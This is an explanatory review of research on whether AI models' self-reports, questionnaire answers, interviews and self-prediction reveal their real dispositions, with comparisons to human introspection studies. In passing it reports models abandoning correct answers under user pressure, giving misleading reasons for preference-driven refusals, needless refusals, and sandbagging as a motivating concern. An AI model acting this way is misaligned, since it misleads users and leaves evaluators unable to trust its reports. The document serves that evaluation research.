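# Whether AI systems' self-reports and comparisons with related models reveal their dispositions

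## What self-reports and related models could tell us about a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The people who build, test and use them need to know how a particular model will behave, for example whether it will drop a correct answer when a user objects, or cheat on a task it cannot finish. Direct tests cover only a small part of the situations a model will encounter, so people also rely on the model's statements about itself and the behaviour of similar models, which are easier to gather.

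A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own traits, values, states or likely behaviour. A related model is one that shares part of its training origin with the model being studied, such as the previous version from the same company. Evaluators use self-reports when they interview models about their values. Developers use related models when they argue, as they sometimes do, that a new model probably lacks a dangerous tendency because similarly trained predecessors showed no sign of it. How much either kind of evidence shows about a particular model is hard to say and depends on what one hopes to learn.

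### Dispositions

We usually want to learn about a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositions such as fragility and solubility in terms of how they characteristically manifest under some stimulus conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, and a model can likewise have a disposition to lie under pressure that no user has yet triggered.

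A disposition in a language model is a rate of behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting how often a model abandons a correct exam answer after the user pushes back. They treat each exam subject as a separate condition with its own rate. A single answer is poor evidence of such a rate, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model abandons correct answers 30% of the time, a tester who tries it five times has about a one in six chance of never seeing it do so.

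A disposition also differs from a momentary internal state. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every word. These may contain a sign of doubt at one point in a conversation even if the model has no general tendency to back down.

Most AI testing measures capability, which is what a system can do. Researchers often call what it tends to do a propensity, which here means the same as disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) lists the European Union's code of practice for AI among the sources that treat propensities as key to explaining and predicting behaviour. Extra capability never hurts, so the standard statistical model of a test has the chance of success climb steadily with it. A tendency can do harm in either direction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All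 You Need*, therefore give each task a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and make the chance of success proportional to

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the tendency, *a* sets how sharp the limits are, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The product is high only between the limits. One of their examples is a system that prefers red things and must choose the pot with more money. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight preference for red spoils the choice. Put $200 in the blue pot and a much stronger preference does no damage. The counting is equally easy both times.

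Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other, then estimated their tendencies on one set of tasks. Those estimates predicted the models' behaviour on tasks that had been held back. This is decent support for treating a disposition as stable enough to measure, although the experimenters had induced these tendencies themselves.

### How a model comes to describe itself

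In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, most of it written by people and some of it about AI. It can then continue almost any document but has no fixed character. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and then on feedback, which raises the probability of the replies that raters prefer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might use it to improve a model's legal drafting, and a researcher might use it to make a model favor risky options.

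All of these stages shape how a model talks about itself. Human writing is full of people explaining what they felt and why they acted, and post-training teaches the model to talk like a helpful assistant. A model can learn to say "I would never do that" from this training without any check of what it would in fact do. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses what philosophers call the gaming problem, in which a system trained on such text can produce the outward signs of an inner state without having the state.

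In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done.

The stages of training also determine how two models are related. A new version often reuses much of its predecessor's data and methods. Sibling models belong to the same generation, and one developer built them with largely the same data and methods. A fine-tuned version starts from another model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the two may have little in common beyond that text. A model's lineage is the whole chain of earlier models, data and methods behind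 it. A relative's behaviour is evidence about a model to the extent that something they share produced it, so the comparison doesn't help if the behaviour came from a stage of training that only one of them went through.

### Four routes to a correct self-report

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator asks a model how often it will give up a correct answer under pushback. The model answers "about 30%", and tests confirm the figure. This could have happened in four ways.

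1. The model had access to its own states. Something inside it that helps to produce the giving way also shaped the answer. It might, for instance, have worked out internally how it would reply to an insistent user and read the answer off from that.
2. It inferred the figure from general knowledge. Training text contains plenty about AI assistants and their habit of agreeing with people, so a model could reach 30% knowing only that it is an assistant.
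3. It recalled a description from training, either of itself or of the assistant its developers wanted.
4. It read its own earlier output. The conversation already held ten such exchanges, it had given way in three of them, and it counted.

A model's self-report gives an observer evidence unavailable elsewhere only when it draws on the model's access to its own states. A model can also answer from general knowledge of AI assistants, recall of its training documents, or the conversation itself. But an observer can study other assistants, the developer can look up the documents, and anyone with the transcript can read it. Answers from these sources may be correct and convenient, but they add no independent evidence. They also tend to fail where the stakes are highest. Inference from general knowledge goes wrong when a model is unlike other assistants, and recall goes wrong when training did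 not produce what the developer intended.

Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same data and effort could not get as reliably. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate it with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people must go by your face, your words or some measurement of your body. For language models, they propose a strict version, in which a model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot.

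Recall and access are hard to separate, because training may leave a model with a stored description of its own habits that nobody wrote down. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this possibility about an experiment in which fine-tuned models reported, with fair accuracy, preferences that their training data never stated. An outside observer could still work out these preferences by sampling the model's choices many times. So whether the model's access counts as privileged depends partly on what the observer is allowed to do.

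### A human precedent

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their own judgments by applying a general theory about what causes what, without introspecting at all.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the linked answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. In another study, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly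 everyone denied that it had influenced them.

Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, used outside observers to investigate where such explanations come from, which errors like these can't establish alone. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts: her looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and then estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. The observers never saw the file and only answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked that person. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

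| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

On intelligence, the participants were nearly perfect, but the observers did slightly better, at .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have just a general description of the situation.

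*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that similarity between observers' and subjects' answers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own cognitive processes, because both groups can be right for different reasons. This objection is serious for the intelligence ratings. It is weaker for the liking ratings, where participants and observers largely agreed on a wrong account, because separate ways of reaching the truth would not normally lead to the same mistakes. Other critics faulted the job-applicant study's statistics, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

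Nisbett and Wilson also noticed an exception. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with some accuracy, how they weighed the evidence in their professional judgments. Nisbett and Wilson thought the experts were remembering rules they had learned, which is the human equivalent of the recall route. As a control, they suggested asking an expert what the average colleague does and checking whether the answer predicts the expert's own judgments as well as the expert's self-report does. Blandfort and Pawar applied the same control to language models by replacing "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general".

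The parallel is limited because Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, plans and attention, and questioned their knowledge of the process that leads to a judgment. Most of their studies also asked about the causes of something already done, whereas an evaluator of models usually wants a forecast. They do cite one case that involves forecasts. Latané and Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present, but outsiders who heard the experiments described predicted that other bystanders would not affect whether they or anyone else helped.

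### Competing definitions of introspection

Introspection, roughly, means forming a self-report by drawing on the internal state or process it describes. Researchers disagree about what more to require.

Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. A model's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants fails this test, because imitation of human writers explains the description better than any link to what happened inside the model. A report based on the model's own output can pass. Comșa and Shanahan accept a case in which a model judged the randomness setting of its text generation from text it had already written.

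In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) find this too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, yet this is not introspection. For Song and colleagues, introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfect. A model would qualify if it could tell from its internal configuration what an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe to discover. They argue on practical grounds that, without such an advantage, asking the model is no different from hiring an external evaluator.

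Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who has tested whether models notice a concept that researchers insert into their activations, makes a similar complaint in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He would reserve the word "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states. Zakharova makes a related philosophical argument that people who introspect cannot be mistaken about whose mental state they are reporting, while a model judging from text relies on information that would support the same judgment about another system.

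Singh and colleagues set two conditions. One is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's ordinary processing, not simply from that processing. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable and would have a direct causal link to the state, but it would not monitor that state as such. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation.

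The comparison with a third party is the most useful of these requirements for predicting behaviour. The threshold alarm would be useful to an evaluator if it went off at the right times, regardless of what it represented. Second-order computation matters more indirectly, because a crude cue can stop tracking the thing it signals when conditions change.

However introspection is defined, though, inspecting a current state is different from knowing a disposition. While a model answers an evaluator's question, it could inspect only the states it is in at that moment, and the states that would make it yield to an angry user arise when it is dealing with one. To predict its own behaviour, the model would have to simulate that situation well or carry lasting information about its own tendencies.

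### How far a report should move an observer

The strength of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change our confidence in the claim.

In an invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad tendency, which is odds of 1 to 9. Models with the tendency deny it 95% of the time, and models without it deny it 99% of the time. A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it lowers the probability only to about 9.6%. An admission has a ratio of 0.05/0.01, or 5, so it raises the odds to 5 to 9 and the probability to about 36%.

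A denial in this example adds little information, because about 90% of denials are true and the evaluator was already 90% confident before asking that the tendency was absent. An admission is much more informative, but only 1.4% of models would make one. Nearly two thirds of those admissions would be false, so an admission is a reason to test further.

Real models' self-reports can be less informative than the invented model's. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, how often it would abandon a correct answer in each exam subject, it always answered 0%, although its measured rate varied by subject. Because the answer stayed the same as the measured rate changed, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't show which subjects have higher rates.

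The same calculation applies to related models. The evaluator has to estimate how much more likely a predecessor is to show no sign of the tendency if the new model lacks it than if the new model has it. If the tendency would come from something new in training, the predecessor would show no sign of it either way, so its good record is almost no evidence about the new model.

The ratio must also allow for what the evaluator already knows. Suppose the 10% came from a survey in which a tenth of AI assistants had the tendency. If the model reports a 10% chance that it has the tendency, and bases that figure on the same general knowledge, treating its report as new evidence would count the survey twice.

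## Questionnaires, interviews and stated values compared with behaviour

A questionnaire is the easiest way to ask a model about its dispositions. Psychologists have written many for people, a model can fill one in within seconds, and the scores look like a personality profile. To find out whether the profile predicts what the model does, researchers have to compare it with the model's measured behaviour.

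Researchers first ask the model to rate statements about itself, usually from 1 to 5, and average the ratings into a score for each trait. Then they give it a task that should bring out the trait, such as a card game in which each extra card turned over may win or lose points. They run both many times, varying the model's standing instructions, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Finally, they calculate whether the model turns over fewer cards in the runs where it scores higher for caution.

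The resulting correlation shows whether answers and behaviour rise and fall together, not whether the answers are true. Suppose a model gave way to users 30% of the time under every setting and always reported 30%. Its reports would be accurate, but the study would find no correlation because neither figure varies. A weak correlation therefore can't prove that a model's reports of its average behaviour are wrong, but it does mean that an evaluator can't use changes in the answers to predict changes in behaviour.

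### Broad personality traits

Most of these studies use the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control to six pretrained models and their post-trained versions. Post-training made the Big Five answers about 40% less variable and led the models to describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. It also made the traits correlate in ways that mostly resemble human personalities.

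Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology, covering risk-taking, stereotyped word associations, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy. Research on people shows how each trait should affect behaviour. For example, agreeable people conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. A few large models did better, but only Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

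They also told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The questionnaire answers clearly showed which runs had received this instruction, but the level of sycophancy mostly did not. In one version of the test, the coefficients were 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy.

This gap is real, but the test was hard to pass. If a model's agreeableness score had reliably predicted *less* sycophancy, the scoring would have counted that as a failure, even though an evaluator could have used that relationship. The Big Five also describe how people act across many kinds of situations, so they predict any single behaviour poorly even in humans, with correlations that rarely exceed .20.

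### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, then tested whether the choice of questionnaire was to blame. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compares the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. Its questions name the exact action and setting, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular game, whereas a Big Five item asks whether you are a cautious person. In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about .47.

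The study covered 11 models that developers released in 2024 and 2025, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. There were four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** the card game.
- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions, rates its confidence, then rates it again on review.
- **Implicit bias:** the model pairs words with social groups, which shows whether its associations follow stereotypes.

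Each model did about 54 runs per task. Nobody told it to behave consistently or warned it that a task would follow the questionnaire.

When the questionnaire and task shared one conversation, the behaviour-specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was .40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, but fell to .25 when implicit bias, the task where the models did worst, was included. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions. Their best correlations on the first three tasks were .06 to .07, and only 3 of 88 correlations across all four tasks were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Models varied widely on the behaviour-specific questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged .75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −.53, meaning it tended to act against its stated intentions.

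The researchers then gave the model the task in a fresh conversation, with the same settings but without the questionnaire. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour in the fresh conversations matched its behaviour in the shared ones.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two |
|---|---|---|---|
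| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy the link vanished, because a model's next words depend on the text in front of it. If the model has already said in the conversation that it will keep to its own judgment, holding firm is the continuation that fits, whatever it would have done otherwise. Here the report shapes the behaviour, whereas in the earlier example of a model that counts its own past answers, the behaviour shaped the report. The wording of the questionnaire adds to the effect. Each version described one policy, either judging independently or deferring when uncertain, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just rated, which alone would make their answers and behaviour correlate.

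Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave way to the conflicting opinion when the questionnaire was in view, but gave way roughly 75% to 100% of the time without it. An evaluator who asked about sycophancy and tested it in the same conversation would have seen the models promise independence and then show it. The evaluator would have been badly wrong about how they treat ordinary users, who don't begin with a questionnaire.

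Honesty held up best, although Kocielnik and colleagues call that result provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire were not true opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. On implicit bias, the models behaved almost identically in both settings, but the runs with the strongest stated intention to avoid bias gave the most stereotyped answers, so taking these statements at face value would have ranked the runs backwards. The researchers compare this result to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing it more. They suspect that safety training changed what the models report more than it changed their associations.

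Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations, at .65 and .66. For the other nine models, the link fell to around zero or below.

Noise may explain some of this. If only the seed, temperature and standing instructions change between runs, much of the variation in behaviour may be random, and no self-report could track it. So the researchers repeated the test with 30 character descriptions, which should create larger and more lasting differences. The self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but they did not start to track behaviour in any model where they had not done so before. The honesty correlation fell from .53 to .38. Giving a chatbot a bold or careful character may therefore change how it describes itself without much changing how it acts.

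Kocielnik and colleagues think questionnaire scores can still help someone choose between models, because models that differed in their self-reports also tended to differ in behaviour.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested a questionnaire written for language models. Its 300 items cover habits peculiar to chatbots, such as needless refusals and unrequested detail, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. Except on verbosity, the models' self-reports did not match their behaviour, whether it was judged by human raters, judged by a language model or measured without a rater. It is therefore hard to argue that questionnaires fail because psychologists wrote them for people.

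### Stated preferences and later choices

Questions about preferences predict behaviour better, at least when the behaviour resembles the question. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. For *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the stated preferences of five models from two companies and then looked for effects on the models' behaviour.

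Each model chose between 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairings, and also ranked 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods correlated at .91 or .92 in every model. The tests of behaviour then used separate queries, so no model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the model's advice correlated with its own preferences at .94 to .98. When the user wanted to split $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were .80 to .91. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less (correlations of .57 to .83). All five models showed all three effects, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

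The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with the recipient. Three of the models almost always called a refusal a personal decision when it involved a well-liked recipient. With disliked recipients, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and more often claimed they had to stay neutral.

Slama and colleagues next gave the models yes-or-no questions about a passage of text and told them that right answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were tiny. One of the first two models answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Refusals were again mixed, with one model refusing more often for recipients it disliked and another for those it liked. Models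 sometimes cited a rule against cheating when their pattern of refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient. These explanations are much like those Nisbett and Wilson collected from people.

Preferences made no detectable difference on longer tasks, which required web searches, programming or hacking. But this part of the study compared only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence in a task that led to a donation did depend on who would receive the donation, so it's too early to conclude that preferences never affect longer work.

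The donation results are impressive, but asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one to give to. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own tastes. Still, the finding matters to anyone who asks a chatbot where to give money. The reading questions were much less closely related to the stated preferences, since they don't call for an opinion of the recipient and training rewards a correct answer regardless. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, partly motivated the study, but Slama and colleagues did not measure it directly.

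Other work also finds that measured preferences predict behaviour less well as the behaviour moves away from the original question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, but the preferred outcomes failed to work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether preferences from direct questions predict behaviour in the final round of strategic games, where a player has no future moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with.

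One way around the problem is to give choices consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. They found stable tendencies, such as preferring technical work to real estate work, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. This is good evidence that models have preferences, in the sense of dispositions to choose, and it doesn't rely on self-reports.

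### How the question changes the gap

The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, through questions that set one value against another. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

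In earlier studies, models had to choose every time. A model with no real preference between truthfulness and privacy still had to pick one, perhaps based on how the question listed them, and that arbitrary choice counted towards the ranking. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. After the researchers dropped these neutral answers, the remaining answers matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7.

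When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. So many models chose neutral answers that too few decisions remained to build a reliable ranking. The same model can therefore look fairly self-aware or not at all, depending on which answers the test allows.

The improved correlation is real, but it covers only comparisons in which a model has a firm view, and it predicts behaviour only in situations that force a decision. In real use, a model can often hedge or ask for more information. The collapse in the last version may mean that the models have no fixed ranking to report. If so, a forced-choice questionnaire would have hidden this by producing a ranking anyway.

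Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. If the ranking guided behaviour at all, this reminder should have brought the model's choices closer to it. A few small models did follow their rankings more closely, but many followed them less closely, and the Claude models did so consistently.

### Interviews about values and preferences

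Interviews let an evaluator follow up an odd answer, which questionnaires don't allow. They also cover subjects that can't easily be checked against behaviour, such as whether a model minds how people treat it. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed a way to make such answers informative. They were mainly interested in consciousness, pain and desire, and thought that models' self-reports at the time were no evidence of any of these, because the models were imitating human writers or repeating what their raters had rewarded.

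One proposal is to train models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, such as how likely they are to get a given problem right. A model that learned to answer these by consulting its own states might do the same on questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers should also stop training the self-reports they want to use as evidence. For example, when a reply in feedback training includes a claim about the model's own feelings, the developer can discard that reply so that training neither rewards nor punishes the claim.

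Perez and Long also proposed checks on the results. An evaluator can reword a question, or put it to variants of the model that differ only trivially, such as in the order of their training examples, and see whether the answer changes. The evaluator can present contrary evidence, which should be less likely to change a report based on introspection than one based on training text. People, for example, rarely stop believing that they are in pain because of a clever argument. Researchers can also look inside the model for a state that fits the report.

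These checks are better at exposing a bad report than at confirming a good one. A thoroughly trained model will give the same answer when the question is reworded or the answer is challenged, whether or not it is accurate, and variants that learned the same descriptions of AI will agree with each other. Inconsistent answers don't prove that a report is wrong either. Perez and Long point out that a model may play different characters in different contexts and describe each one correctly. They also warn that training a model both to be truthful and to report a certain preference could give it that preference.

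*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports an early attempt to compare models' stated preferences with their behaviour. The two generally matched, but only in certain models and more clearly under some conditions than others. Answers to a wellbeing questionnaire were mostly inconsistent when the researchers altered the prompt without changing its meaning.

Anthropic now interviews its Claude models before release and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its testing. It first included a model welfare assessment in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers automated interviews, longer manual ones, tests of which tasks the model prefers, and assessments by the outside group Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist. The psychiatric sessions took 20 hours, according to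 Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

Anthropic scored how well the automated interviews agreed with each other, and tested the effect of leading questions by having interviewers nudge the model towards particular answers. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary of the card's welfare chapter, Mythos Preview was the most consistent of seven generations of Claude and the hardest to nudge. *Eleos AI Research*, another page of the same notes, reports that Eleos also found Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Opus 4 on these topics.

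Trained answers are harder to rule out, because a model that had learned them well would pass both checks. In 83% of the interviews, Mythos Preview's answers included a warning that training might have made its self-reports unreliable. The warning is reasonable, but it may also come from training. Comparing the self-reports with the model's activations helps more. Anthropic used probes, which look for signs of emotion concepts in the activations, and found that the readings correlated with the model's stated preferences. *Model Welfare*, also from those notes, lists this correlation among several signs that justify slightly more confidence in the self-reports.

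In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later Claude model, Mowshowitz argues that the model answered questions about its welfare as if it had learned in training how to respond to them.

More recent cards also report consistent self-ratings. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's ratings of its own sentiment were among the highest and most consistent of any model the company had evaluated. Its emotional tone in training, real use and behavioural tests was neutral to mildly positive, so the interviews and the behaviour agree only loosely. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had a mildly positive view of its circumstances, and its ratings were also highly consistent.

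Opus 5 gave a less stable answer about whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's estimate of the probability fell from 41% to between 15% and 35% after it read a draft of its own system card and other internal documents. By Perez and Long's standard, a shift this large suggests that the estimate depended more on outside information than on introspection. A firmer conclusion would require knowing how much comparable documents change the model's estimates on other subjects.

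## Whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model can

Researchers can check a model's prediction of its own answer by asking it the question, whereas nobody can check its estimate of whether it is a moral patient. To test for privileged access as well as accuracy, researchers train the model and a second model to predict the first model's answers, then compare how well they do.

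### The original experiment

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, all now several generations old. The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers gave a model, M1, short prompts and recorded its answers. It might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji".
2. In separate conversations, they asked M1 about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter. Here the correct reply is "u". They fine-tuned M1 on 30,000 such questions with their correct replies.
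3. They fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions, taking the correct replies from M1's actual answers.
4. They tested how well each model predicted M1 on six sets of prompts that they had kept out of the training.

The researchers also asked whether M1 would give an even number or choose the option that brought in more money. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could "predict" its whole answer by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the question. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

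Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy. Llama reached 48.5% on its own answers, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's answers, reached only 31.8% on them. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain why it predicted Llama's answers less accurately than Llama did. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting its own answers.

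The training replies reflected only M1's most likely answer, but the self-trained models also learned something about how often they would give each possible answer when their word choices were partly random. On one task, about the second letter of an animal's name, self-training reduced the error in Llama's predicted frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training reduced it only to 21.3.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned M1, the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about M1's own behaviour, and it also changed M1's answers to other prompts. Where an answer had changed, M1's forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If M1 had merely memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, its forecasts should have stayed closer to the old answers.

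The advantage did not extend to every task. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting features of a long reply, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Self-training also did not clearly improve results on tests of whether a model could coordinate with copies of itself or underperform on purpose. On sycophancy, which matters more to an evaluator, Llama learned to predict whether it would switch answers under influences such as "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's switches slightly better, at 76.5%.

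Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful forecasts came from self-simulation. In the Mount Fuji example, the model would first compute "Fuji" internally, as it would if it were answering, and then identify its second letter. This would explain the failures on long replies, because a model can't compute a whole film review internally before it starts writing.

### The objection from similarity

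M1 and M2 also differed in their training data and methods, which could give M1 an advantage even without introspection. Someone who grew up in a village can predict what another villager will call a bread roll better than a visitor with a phrasebook can, without access to the other villager's mind. Similarly, Llama already has its own associations, whereas GPT-4o has to learn them from examples. Running the contest in both directions doesn't remove this problem, because each model could have the same advantage when predicting itself.

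Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, or weights. They didn't fine-tune any of them. Their method relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every string of text. Given two sentences that differ only in whether one is grammatical, the model's direct preference is

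D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

which is positive if the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, in eight different wordings. The probabilities of its possible replies gave a second number, the prompted preference M. If model A can consult its own knowledge of language, its M should follow its own D more closely than it follows the D of another model, B.

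A model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it should have some advantage in predicting its own answers even without introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore measured the similarity of each pair of models in two ways. One was the correlation between their direct preferences. The other ranked pairs by origin, from most to least similar: a model and itself, versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, a pretrained model and its post-trained version, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. They then used a regression, which separates the effects of several factors, to test whether a model's prompted answers matched its own preferences more closely than similarity alone would predict.

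They found no such effect. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed enough to be informative, more similar models predicted each other better. But a model's prompted answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched those of a version with a different random start. Once the regression accounted for similarity between models, the answers matched the model's own preferences slightly less well than expected. The researchers repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the next word, on Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The results were much the same, and restricting the analysis to large models made no difference.

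### Why a near-identical sibling is the best rival

In an experiment like Binder and colleagues', the hardest model for M1 to outperform would be a sibling trained on the same text by the same methods, because the sibling already has nearly everything M1 has, including its facts, vocabulary and habits of phrasing. This also makes the comparison the fairest test of privileged access. If M1 still predicts its own answers better, its advantage must come from something particular to M1. If the sibling does equally well, an evaluator learns nothing from M1's predictions that they couldn't have learned from the sibling's.

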